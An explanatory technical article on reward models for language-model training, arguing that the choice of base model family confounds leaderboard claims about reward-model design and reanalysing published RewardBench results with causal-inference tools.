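# Base Model Family as a Confounder in Claims About Reward Model Design

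## What is a reward model, and what changes between two of them?

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to score how good a response to a prompt is, usually as a single number. Developers use these scores to train other language models or to pick the best of several outputs. Reward models became common with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. To make a reward model, developers copy an existing language model and train the copy on labelled comparisons until it can predict which of two texts people are likely to prefer (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*).

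A reward model starts as a copy of another model, called the base model. Base models come in families that share a pretraining line, such as Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. By early 2025, the most popular public ranking of reward models had more than 150 entries. Developers attribute high places in it to features such as cleaner data or a new loss function, but two entries seldom differ only in the credited feature, and they often have different base models too.

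### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference data, which consists of prompts with two responses each and a label for the better one. The label can come from a person or from another language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two public collections. One has about 270,000 pairs labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other has 80,000 pairs that the developer Skywork selected from existing datasets.

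To turn such pairs into a score, most developers use a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality, and that the gap between two qualities fixes the probability that one response beats the other. If the reward model gives the chosen response the score a and the rejected one the score b, then

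P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

and the training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = ln(1 + e^(b − a))

Malik and colleagues use the example of a question asking what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. One response correctly answers "acute scalene" and another answers "obtuse". If the reward model scores the right answer 1.2 and the wrong one 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. Training adjusts the weights to widen the gap, in proportion to one minus the probability, so this pair has more than twice as much influence in the wrong order as in the right one. Once the gap reaches 3, the loss is only 0.05 and the pair has almost no further influence.

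The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 3 from one reward model can't be compared directly with a 3 from another. Comparisons between reward models have to rely mostly on how they order responses.

To make a scalar reward model, developers replace the part of the base model that predicts the next word with a linear layer, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last internal state. The new layer has only a few thousand weights, and the billions of others come from the base model. Training usually adjusts all of them, though some developers freeze the base model's weights and train only the new layer.

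A second approach, regression, replaces the comparison with ratings. Annotators rate each response on several attributes, such as coherence, correctness and verbosity, and the model learns to predict the ratings by minimising the squared error. It outputs a score for each attribute, and someone has to decide how to combine them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) searched a grid of weights, some negative, for the combination that best reproduced the preferences in a validation set. Regression models have topped the leaderboard more than once, among them ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.

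Generative reward models keep the text output. In the version described in *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a prompt with two responses, writes a critique or a check of the solution, and ends with a verdict for one of them. Training usually uses reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, which is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Written reasoning is optional, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) also includes judges trained to give only the verdict. An ordinary chat model can do the same job with a suitable prompt and no reward training, and such prompted judges appear in the same rankings as trained reward models.

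### Two ways of using the score

Best-of-N sampling is the simpler use. A language model (the policy) writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The policy's weights do not change. Malik and colleagues used N = 16 in their tests. Only the order of the scores matters, and the result can be no better than the best of the N responses. A generative model that judges pairs produces no scores to sort, so Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, ran theirs as a knockout tournament over ten candidates.

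Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO raises the probability of responses that score better than expected and lowers that of the others, with a limit on how far one update can move. Over many updates the policy could drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and what the policy actually maximises is the average of

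r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the probability that the policy now gives to that response, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training began. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05, so a response that has become twenty times as probable loses 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15 points of reward.

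PPO uses the size of the scores as well as their order. It is also more sensitive to which model the reward model started from. In Malik and colleagues' runs, PPO often failed to improve the policy when the policy and the reward model had started from different post-trained models.

### What the benchmarks measure

Running PPO once per candidate takes a lot of compute, so developers usually compare reward models on fixed test sets. Lambert and colleagues released the first widely used one, RewardBench, in 2024. Each item has a prompt, a response that the benchmark's makers verified as better, and a worse one. The reward model scores each response separately and is correct if the better one scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. The 2,985 items cover four sections: chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning, which includes code with and without planted bugs.

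Within a year or so, the leading models had little room left to improve on that test. RewardBench 2, from the same institute, has 1,865 new items, each with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. This format alone makes the test harder. A model that ranks the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time scores 90% on pairs, but would score 0.9³, or 73%, against three wrong answers if its errors were independent. Real errors cluster, so the format lowers scores by less than that, but Malik and colleagues also chose harder material, and scores on the new benchmark are about 20 points lower than on the old one.

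The items cover six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (whether the response is on topic) and ties. Ties questions have many right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." According to the leaderboard run by Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), a model does well on ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

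The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each item counts for more in a smaller domain. One item moves the overall score by 0.10 points in precise instruction following, which has 160 items, and by 0.03 points in focus, which has 495. Anything that helps a base model follow exact instructions therefore raises the overall score more than the number of items would suggest.

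### What can differ between two entries

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists ten open reward models with their RewardBench ranks in September 2025. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was sixth and ArmoRM was 24th. It would be easy to read this as a win for Bradley–Terry training over regression. But the Skywork model has a Gemma 2 base with 27 billion parameters, and ArmoRM a Llama 3 base with 8 billion. The data differ as well: Skywork's selection of 80,000 pairs on one side and, by the account of Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, 569,000 rated samples covering 19 attributes on the other. Two ranks cannot tell these differences apart. A fuller list of what may vary looks like this:

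| What differs | Choices in published reward models |
|---|---|
| Model family | Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Mistral |
| Size | from under 1 billion parameters to 340 billion |
| Post-training stage of the base | pretrained only; after training on example answers; after preference training; after reinforcement learning |
| Preference data | from tens of thousands of pairs to 26 million; labels from people or from language models |
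| Loss | Bradley–Terry, squared error on ratings, quantile regression |
| Output form | one number, several numbers, a written verdict |
| Tuning | learning rate, number of passes over the data, which checkpoint to keep |
| Random seed | starting weights of the new layer, order of the data |

The post-training stage is easy to overlook because tables usually leave it out of the model's name. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B as a raw pretrained model and as a chat version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Ai2's Tulu 3 8B starts from the same pretrained weights, and Ai2 released a checkpoint after each of its three post-training stages. Most tables list a reward model that starts from any of these as "Llama 3.1 8B".

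Differences in tuning and random seed are minor compared with a ten-point gap between reward models, but not compared with the gap between neighbouring places on a leaderboard. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained the same reward model on Gemma 2 9B with five random seeds and got a mean of 77.4 on RewardBench 2, with a standard deviation of 0.8. At that spread, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than a point over a third of the time. In Malik and colleagues' published table, the entries from eighth to fifteenth place lie within 1.4 points of each other.

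Selecting the best of several runs adds to this. Ahrabian and colleagues tried ten learning rates for every Bradley–Terry model and kept the best checkpoint of the run. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and report the best one for each pairing of base model and data. This is sensible practice, but if the standard deviation between runs is 0.8 points, the best of ten equally good runs will score about 1.2 points above their average by luck alone. A developer who tunes a new method over many runs and compares it with a single run of a rival method starts with roughly that advantage.

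### Which families lead

Reward models have never been spread evenly across base models. In the top 20 that Lambert and colleagues published in 2024, the first three models were built on the newly released Llama 3, and about half of the list was built on Mistral's models. By December 2024, Llama 3.x had become the dominant base. Ahrabian and colleagues report that it accounted for more than 50% of RewardBench's top 30, though their chart shows exactly 50%.

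RewardBench 2 started out much the same. Of the 21 leading entries in the 2025 paper, nine were built on Llama 3.x, four on Gemma 2 and three on Qwen. Four were closed models from Google and Anthropic used as judges, and one had an undisclosed base. Seven of the 21 came from a single developer, Skywork, so a count by family partly reflects one team's data and practices.

During 2026 Qwen moved up, mostly through generative systems. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen application team, published a comparison in June 2026. These rows from it show the leading places on RewardBench 2 under the standard protocol, followed by two further scalar models:

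| System | Base model | Output form | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM | Qwen3.5-27B | generative, with tools and checklists | 85.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama 3.1 8B | scalar | 84.1 |
| Skill-RM | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | generative, with tools and checklists | 82.9 |
| Auto-Rubric | Qwen3-32B | generative, with rubrics | 82.3 |
| RewardAgent | Qwen3.5-27B | generative, with verifiers | 82.0 |
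| Prompted judge | Qwen3.5-27B | generative | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3-8B | scalar | 78.2 |
| INF-ORM | Llama 3.1 70B | scalar | 76.5 |

The best scalar model in the comparison still has a Llama base from 2024, and research from late 2026 shows a similar split. Wang, Donoway and Murfet worked with Gemma 2, and *Diffusion Reward Models* puts its new scoring head on a frozen Llama 3 model. Raychev and colleagues trained their generative judges on Qwen 3, in sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and Su and colleagues report results for a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. One exception is *RRC* (2026), which compares scalar and generative reward models on the same two Llama bases.

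In Chen and colleagues' full comparison, every open generative system whose name identifies its base model is built on Qwen, while two of the three scalar models are built on Llama. Anyone who uses this comparison to test whether written judgements beat plain scores is therefore also comparing Qwen with Llama. The base model family may be a confounder, meaning a common cause of both the design and the score.

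## When does the base model distort a claim about design?

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on Qwen3-8B with a new loss function, and the model scores 78 on RewardBench 2. The effect of the new loss is the difference between that score and what the model would have scored with the old loss and the same base model, size, data and tuning. If it would have scored 76, the new loss added two points. But the new loss lowered the score if the old one would have given 79, even if the model ranks high on the leaderboard.

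Statisticians call these two scores potential outcomes. Y(1) is the score with the new design, and Y(0) is the score with the old one, with everything else equal. The causal effect is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is the mean of that difference over a set of reward models. A leaderboard usually shows only one of the two scores for each entry.

In medicine, a patient who took a drug cannot also have gone without it, so the other outcome is never observed. Reward models are easier to study because the developer can copy the base model and train it with and without the design change. The two scores will then differ by the effect of the change plus some noise from the random seed. But training both versions can take a lot of compute. *LMUnit* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek et al., 2024) reports about 40,000 GPU hours for its training experiments. Developers therefore often compare their model with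 someone else's instead of training the second version themselves.

*LeakScale* (2026) treats a similar problem in the same terms. The treatment is exposure to test questions during training, the outcome is benchmark accuracy, and the target is the effect of that exposure on accuracy. A model may have seen the test questions without scoring higher as a result. Similarly, when two reward models have different base models, that difference is a possible cause of the gap between them but not necessarily the actual one.

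Holding everything else equal also requires deciding how to tune each base. Malik and colleagues ran most of their early search for learning rates and training length on one base, the Tulu 3 8B checkpoint trained on example answers. Using the same settings for every other base would show which base does best with settings that suit Tulu. Most developers probably want to know which base does best with settings chosen for it, which requires an equally thorough search on each one.

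### The causal diagram

The background causes that matter most for reward models are the developer, the release date and the budget. Each affects both the choice of base model and the choice of design. A team that started in mid-2024 could use Llama 3 but not Qwen 3, and it chose among the designs that people were discussing then. Budget can also limit the choice of base model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used no base model above 8 billion parameters, because of training cost and ease of deployment.

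The base model and the design both directly affect a reward model's score. So do the preference data and the tuning, which depend on the developer and the budget.

One path runs backwards along the arrow from the design to the developer, then forwards through the base model to the score. The design doesn't influence the score along this path, but the path makes them correlate. A path that begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment, here the design, is called a back-door path, and the distortion it produces is called confounding.

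Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) drew a diagram of this kind for tests of factual knowledge in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* In these tests, early language models such as BERT and GPT-2 had to complete sentences about facts such as a person's birthplace. People's habits of expression shape both a model's training text and the wording of the test, so a model may do well because the wording happens to suit it. On questions about the languages a person speaks, BERT-large's accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 65.4% depending on the phrasing.

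### Adjustment and overlap

If the variables behind the back-door paths are on record, a formula can remove their influence. Cao and colleagues give it in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Here do(X = x) means that somebody sets X to x, as opposed to merely finding it there. Z is a set of variables that blocks every back-door path and includes nothing that X itself affects. With average scores, and the base family as the only variable in Z, this becomes

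E[score | do(design = d)] = Σ_b E[score | design = d, family = b] · P(family = b)

In words: average the design's scores within each family, then weight the families by their share among all the reward models, instead of their share among the users of that design. Take sixteen invented reward models:

| | Strong family | Weak family |
|---|---|---|
| New design | 6 models, average 82 | 2 models, average 72 |
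| Old design | 2 models, average 80 | 6 models, average 70 |

The plain averages are 79.5 for the new design and 72.5 for the old, a gap of seven points. Each family supplies half of the sixteen models, so the adjusted averages weight the families equally and come to 77 and 75. The design accounts for two points of the gap, and the other five arise because its users chose the strong family more often. In worse cases, the pooled gap can have the opposite sign from the gap within every family, which is called Simpson's paradox.

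Adjusting for family blocks only the path that runs through the family. A developer with better data and more thorough tuning will still make the design it prefers look good. Blocking those paths too means adding size, data and tuning to Z, which soon leaves too few models to compare. Five families, three size classes and three data sets already make 45 cells for each design, while Malik and colleagues' table of leading models has 21 entries.

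The formula also requires overlap, which means that every design must occur in every family. If the two old-design models on the strong family were missing from the invented table, that cell would have no average. Statistical software might still print an estimate, but the estimate would depend on an assumption about the missing cell, for instance that the difference between the old and new designs is the same in both families.

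Overlap is often poor. Chen and colleagues' comparison, for example, includes no open generative systems on Llama. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the first RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data, so those 20 entries provide far fewer than 20 independent comparisons. The same team also compared several modified losses on Gemma 2 27B, and none beat the original Skywork model on average over seven benchmarks. Family cannot confound that result because all the models share the same base. But the result also does not show how the losses would perform on Llama or Qwen, and Liu and colleagues limit their claim accordingly.

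### Confounding, effect modification and inseparable factors

"It's just the base model" can be a complaint about three different situations, and they call for different remedies.

The invented table is an example of confounding. Reward models with the new design were more likely to use a strong base model family, and much of the apparent gain disappeared in comparisons within families. Adjusting for family corrects for this if each family includes reward models with both the old and new designs, and if there are good records of which base model each one used.

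Effect modification is different from distortion. It occurs when a design has a real effect, but the size or sign of that effect depends on the base model family. When Malik and colleagues added Skywork's pairs to Ai2's Tulu preference pairs, the best score rose by 9.6 points on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and by 3.4 points on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A pooled average would fall between these gains and depend on the mix of Qwen and Llama models, so a developer with a particular base in mind would do better with the separate figures.

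The base model's size can also change the effect of a design choice. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared ordinary next-word training with a combination of three losses. The combination raised the average score across six test sets by 2.9 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.5 points on the 70B version.

Some factors always occur together. In the published tables, Skywork's 26 million curated pairs appear only in reward models that Skywork trained with its own settings. Reanalyzing those tables cannot separate the effect of the pairs from that of the settings, and adding more entries of the same kind would not help. Someone has to train the missing combinations, ideally all of them, in a crossed experiment.

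A model family is itself a bundle of this sort. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 differ in pretraining text, tokenization and post-training. Swapping one for the other in an otherwise identical recipe can show that the family matters, but not which of these differences is responsible.

### When post-training belongs to the treatment

The base model's post-training stage clearly affects a reward model's score. With the same two data sets, Malik and colleagues' best reward model scored 64.9 when built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B and 72.8 when built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Holding the stage fixed controls for this effect, but in some cases it also removes part of what is under study.

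Some designs need a base at a particular training stage. A judge that reads instructions and writes a verdict works badly from a base that has never learned to follow instructions. Starting every design from raw pretrained weights would be formally fair, but it would test a version of the judge that few people would build. A developer may also choose the design first and then post-train the base to suit it. The training stage is then an effect of the design, and the back-door rule keeps such variables out of Z because adjusting for them removes some of the design's effect.

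Post-training can also expose a base model to the data that a later comparison is meant to test. Ai2 used its Tulu preference data to train the second post-training checkpoint of Tulu 3 8B. Malik and colleagues later started reward models from that checkpoint and trained some of them only on Skywork's pairs. Their table correctly lists the training data for those models as "Skywork", but the checkpoint had already been trained on the Tulu preferences. These runs therefore cannot serve as a baseline without Tulu data for measuring what that data contributes.

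So a paper that makes a claim about design has to state which model training started from. "This loss helps when training starts from a chat model" and "this recipe gives the best reward model from these pretrained weights" are both sensible claims, but they require different comparisons.

### Two points between Skywork-Reward-V2 and LMUnit

At the top of Malik and colleagues' table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1 and LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B scores 82.1. The Skywork model is a plain scalar reward model trained on an enormous data set. LMUnit receives the prompt, the response, and a question about the response, such as "Does the response arrive at the correct solution?". It assigns a probability to each score from 0 to 6 and uses the weighted average as its rating. The two-point gap alone doesn't show that plain scores and a large data set work better than explicit questions, because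 the base models also differ.

| What differs | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Skywork | Contextual AI |
| Family | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
| Parameters | 8 billion | 72 billion |
| Post-training stage | chat version | chat version for the Llama models; unstated for Qwen |
| Training data | 26 million preference pairs | about 61,000 pairs and 23,000 single rated responses |
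| Source of labels | people, and language models guided by people's labels | existing ratings, and synthetic ratings with written reasons |
| Loss | Bradley–Terry | next-word loss, squared error and a preference loss |
| Output | one number from a linear layer | average over the probabilities of seven scores |
| Extra input at test time | none | a question written for each benchmark domain |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000001 |
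| Batch size | 10,240 | 64 |
| Longest training text | about 16,000 tokens | about 8,000 tokens |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the data and settings for their Llama models, and the table is based on the assumption that they used the same ones for Qwen. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, lists entangled modelling choices and unequal amounts of training data among the known confounders in model comparisons, and this pair has both.

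The two-point gap is weak evidence even for which model ranks higher. Nearly all of it comes from precise instruction following, where Skywork leads by 11.9 points, a difference of only 19 items. The two models average 87.7 and 87.6 over the other five domains. If the items were a random sample and the models erred independently, the standard error of the overall gap would be about 1.5 points, so a new set of items could plausibly reverse the order.

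The choice of questions also affects the score. LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B scores 82.1 with tailored questions and 78.1 with one generic question, "Is the response helpful?", for every item. The effect of tailored questions varies by model. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' table, Claude Opus 4 scores one point higher with them than under its standard prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores almost five points lower. Evaluation set-up also affects scores for models other than reward models. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) changed only the evaluation set-up, keeping the test questions, model weights and decoding fixed, and the accuracy of Qwen3-4B ranged from 39.8% to 75.4%.

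Both developers also trained a version on the other family, which allows a closer comparison:

| Family | Skywork-Reward-V2 | LMUnit | Skywork's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 84.1 (8B) | 80.5 (70B) | +3.6 |
| Qwen | 78.4 (8B) | 82.1 (72B) | −3.7 |

Skywork scores higher on Llama and LMUnit scores higher on Qwen. Both gaps are sizeable, but they nearly cancel when averaged, so back-door adjustment with equal weights gives 81.25 against 81.3. This looks more like effect modification than confounding.

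The evidence for this comes from only four runs, but the obvious alternatives don't explain the reversal well. LMUnit has over 60 billion more parameters in both rows, so for size to explain it, the extra parameters would have to help much more on Qwen than on Llama. The Qwen generations also differ, since Skywork uses Qwen 3 and LMUnit uses Qwen 2.5. But Skywork's data did worse on the older generation, with Liu and colleagues reporting 67.2 on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, so a closer match would probably widen LMUnit's lead. Seed noise is also unlikely to explain the reversal. If each run varies by the 0.8 points that Wang, Donoway and Murfet measured on Gemma 2, the 7.3-point swing between the two rows is more than four standard deviations.

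It is unknown whether the data, the loss, the questions or the tuning interacts with the base model family, because all four change together in both rows. The original two points do show that an 8-billion-parameter model can match or beat one nine times its size on this benchmark, so size alone does not determine the ranking.

### Does a user need to know the cause?

The confound may not matter to someone who wants to download a finished reward model. The Skywork model is much smaller and scores higher, whether the higher score comes from Llama or from the 26 million pairs.

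The user is right for that decision, because they will run the same weights that Malik and colleagues tested, including the base model. They need to predict how well the reward model will perform, not explain why. RewardBench 2 scores predict this well if the use resembles the test. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average results in best-of-16 sampling. The user should still check that they can reproduce the set-up behind the ranking, since LMUnit's higher score depends on having a suitable question for each kind of task.

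The argument fails once the user changes the base model. Malik and colleagues advise people who plan to run PPO to take the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and train it within their own set-up, instead of downloading the checkpoint. That set-up often uses a different base model, so the user needs to know how the recipe performs on that one. By Liu and colleagues' figures, someone who applied Skywork's recipe to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct hoping for a score of 84.1 would get a model that scores 17 points lower.

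## How much does the base model matter when the training recipe is fixed?

Ahrabian and colleagues compared how one recipe performs on 40 chat models, tuning each with equal care. A developer would ideally consult a comparison like this before moving a recipe to another base. The models range from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to a Falcon model with 10.3 billion, the largest size their hardware could train. They come from ten developers, with eleven from Alibaba but only one from Stability AI.

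Ahrabian and colleagues trained all the reward models on HelpSteer2, a small set of responses that people rated on five attributes. It has about 10,000 pairs, according to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on a series of Nvidia language models. The team trained each base model with two losses. Bradley–Terry training made one pass over preference labels for these pairs, and regression made two passes over the ratings. They tried ten learning rates for each base and loss, about 800 runs in total, and tested the models on the first RewardBench.

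### The lead over Llama

To limit the effect of size, they divided the models into three groups and compared the best model in each group with the Llama 3.x model, which they treated as the default.

| Size group | Loss | Llama default | Best base | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 3 billion | Bradley–Terry | Llama 3.2 1B, 55.6 | Gemma 2 2B, 69.9 | 14.3 |
| under 3 billion | regression | Llama 3.2 1B, 67.8 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 78.6 | 10.8 |
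| 3 to 6 billion | Bradley–Terry | Llama 3.2 3B, 56.9 | Qwen 2.5 3B, 70.5 | 13.6 |
| 3 to 6 billion | regression | Llama 3.2 3B, 77.7 | Qwen 2.5 3B, 80.8 | 3.1 |
| 6 billion and up | Bradley–Terry | Llama 3.1 8B, 68.7 | Qwen 2.5 7B, 76.1 | 7.4 |
| 6 billion and up | regression | Llama 3.1 8B, 83.2 | Gemma 2 9B, 88.1 | 4.9 |

Ahrabian and colleagues describe the gains as 3% to 14%. These figures match the table if they are percentage points. The relative gains range from 4% to 26%.

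The best Qwen 2.5 model beat Llama in all three groups under both loss functions. Gemma 2 did the same in the two groups where it had a model. For some other families, the result depended on the loss function. Phi-3 small beat Llama 3.1 8B by 5.4 points under Bradley–Terry but trailed it by 10.8 under regression. Falcon3 10B led by 2.7 points under regression but trailed by 11 under Bradley–Terry.

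The 14-point gain is a poor guide to the effect of changing the base model family. Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Llama 3.2 1B. Llama's score of 55.6 is also close to the 50 that guessing would give, so its training had hardly worked. Qwen 2.5 and Llama are the most closely matched in size, at 3 billion parameters and at 7 to 8 billion. Under regression, Qwen leads by 3.1 and 3.3 points, with a slightly smaller model each time. Three points is probably the better estimate of the difference between these two families on this dataset, because regression trained both well.

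Within a single family, size and generation made a larger difference than that. Under regression, Qwen 2.5 scored 59.0 at 0.5 billion parameters and 86.5 at 7 billion. At 7 billion parameters, Qwen 1.5 scored 75.2 and Qwen 2 scored 81.0, and all three generations were released within eight months of 2024. Listing a base only as "Qwen" therefore hides differences of 11 points between models of the same size. Newer models did not always score higher. Llama 3 8B scored 84.3, about a point above Llama 3.1 8B.

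### Two losses, two rankings

Regression beat Bradley–Terry on 37 of the 40 base models, and its average score across all 40 was 13 points higher. Besides using a different loss function, regression made twice as many passes over the data and learned from ratings on five attributes, while Bradley–Terry learned from preference labels that left out pairs the annotators could not tell apart.

The tables in Ahrabian and colleagues' paper give little support to their conclusion that regression relies less on the quality of the base model. They reason that the gap in scores between the two losses is much smaller for strong models such as Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. But the gap for Gemma 2 9B is 15.8 points, which is above average, and most of the smallest gaps belong to weak models. Regression scores also vary more across base models (53.9 to 88.1) than Bradley–Terry scores do (54.5 to 76.1).

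The two losses also rank the bases differently. Across the 40 models, the correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.37. Falcon3 10B comes third under regression but ties for 33rd under Bradley–Terry with Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a model about one-seventeenth its size.

These two models are unlikely to be equally good bases. Ahrabian and colleagues report more overfitting and instability with Bradley–Terry, and 14 of the 40 models scored below 60 with it. The Bradley–Terry ranking probably reflects mostly which bases happened to train well on very little data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports similarly low Bradley–Terry scores for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct trained on MultiPref-8K, another small preference set. The standard version scored 44.7% on RewardBench, which is worse than guessing, and a version with hard labels scored 58.6%.

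More data can change the results substantially. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct reached 92.0 on RewardBench after Bradley–Terry training on 82,000 pairs, including HelpSteer2. The same base scored 76.1 in Ahrabian and colleagues' Bradley–Terry runs. They acknowledge that larger datasets might make some bases behave differently, and this comparison suggests that the gaps they found between bases under Bradley–Terry training, in particular, may not carry over to a well-trained reward model.

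### Can ordinary benchmarks identify a good base?

Training dozens of reward models to find the best base takes a lot of compute; the whole project used about 4,500 GPU hours, even with small models and little data. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore asked whether existing benchmark results could narrow the search. They collected results from 33 common language model benchmarks in areas such as maths, coding, reading and safety, and added training figures such as the number of parameters.

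Several benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with RewardBench scores. The highest was for ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool language models. These correlations appear to use the regression scores, because only those scores fit the accompanying remark that all models reach about 90–95% on RewardBench's chat section. A benchmark that predicts the regression ranking might be much worse at predicting the Bradley–Terry ranking.

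A developer needs to know which few models to try, so the study also measured how well the top places agree. For a shortlist of length k, the measure is

coverage = (models in the top k on both tests) / k

Shortlists drawn at random from 40 models would average a coverage of 0.125 at k = 5 and 0.25 at k = 10. For its main comparison, the study kept only benchmarks with coverage of at least 0.4 at k = 5 and 0.7 at k = 10. A benchmark could therefore qualify with only two of the five best base models on its shortlist of five. Ahrabian and colleagues judged coverage at the top too low for choosing a model.

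High correlation and poor coverage can easily occur together. The regression scores span 34 points, and almost any test of ability can tell a very weak model from a strong one. But the top five are within four points of each other, so small errors can reorder them.

To improve the shortlist, Ahrabian and colleagues combined the benchmarks in an elastic net, a form of regression that penalises large weights. It chooses the weights w to minimise

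squared error + α[ρ Σ|w| + (1 − ρ) Σw² / 2]

The first penalty term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. α sets the strength of the penalty, and ρ sets the balance between the two terms. Five features kept a non-zero weight: two coding tests (HumanEval+ and MBPP+), a toxic language test (ToxiGen), an instruction-following test (IFEval) and the number of parameters. For shortlists of five to ten models, coverage was on average 18% higher than with the single most correlated benchmark. If that means percentage points, the shortlist gained one or two correct models.

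The comparison gives the elastic net an advantage over a single benchmark, which has no weights to fit. Ahrabian and colleagues chose the elastic net's settings by cross-validation, holding out a tenth of the models at a time, but then fitted it to all 40 models and measured coverage on the same 40. The improvement could be much smaller on models outside the sample.

The five features are also weak evidence of which skills make a good reward model, although the way Ahrabian and colleagues match them to sections of RewardBench (coding with reasoning, ToxiGen with safety) sounds sensible. The benchmark results overlap so much that five combinations of them account for about 97% of the variation. With inputs this similar, an elastic net may keep one and drop another that would have predicted nearly as well. Here it gave no weight to ANLI, the best single predictor.

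The 40 models are not independent observations either. Four of them, Meta's chat version and three Tulu checkpoints, descend from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. If all 40 were independent, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.89. If the ten developers were the independent units, the interval would be 0.34 to 0.95. The right interval is somewhere in between, because different sizes from one developer add some information. To test whether the method works for a new family, one could leave out all models from one developer and predict their scores from the rest.

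Easy questions on RewardBench limit these results more than wrong labels do. Ahrabian and colleagues checked 50 of the items that their ten best models most often got wrong, and the majority vote of three annotators agreed with the benchmark's label on 98% of them. But 36 of the 40 regression models score above 90 on the chat section, so that section, which makes up a quarter of the overall score, hardly separates them. The harder RewardBench 2 came out after these experiments, and the same benchmarks may not predict scores on it.

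### What post-training adds

The 40 chat models differ in post-training as well as pretraining. To look at post-training alone, Ahrabian and colleagues trained regression reward models from six checkpoints descended from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Three come from successive stages of Tulu 3: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO) on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

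| Starting checkpoint | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 after the final stage | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Hermes 3 (supervised fine-tuning and DPO) | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |
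| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta's chat version) | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the overall score by 11.3 points, mostly through gains in safety and harder chat. The two later stages together then lowered it by four points, with the largest loss in reasoning. This surprised Ahrabian and colleagues because the final stage is meant to improve maths. They note that only 31% of the reasoning items are about maths and the rest are about code, but they don't settle on a cause.

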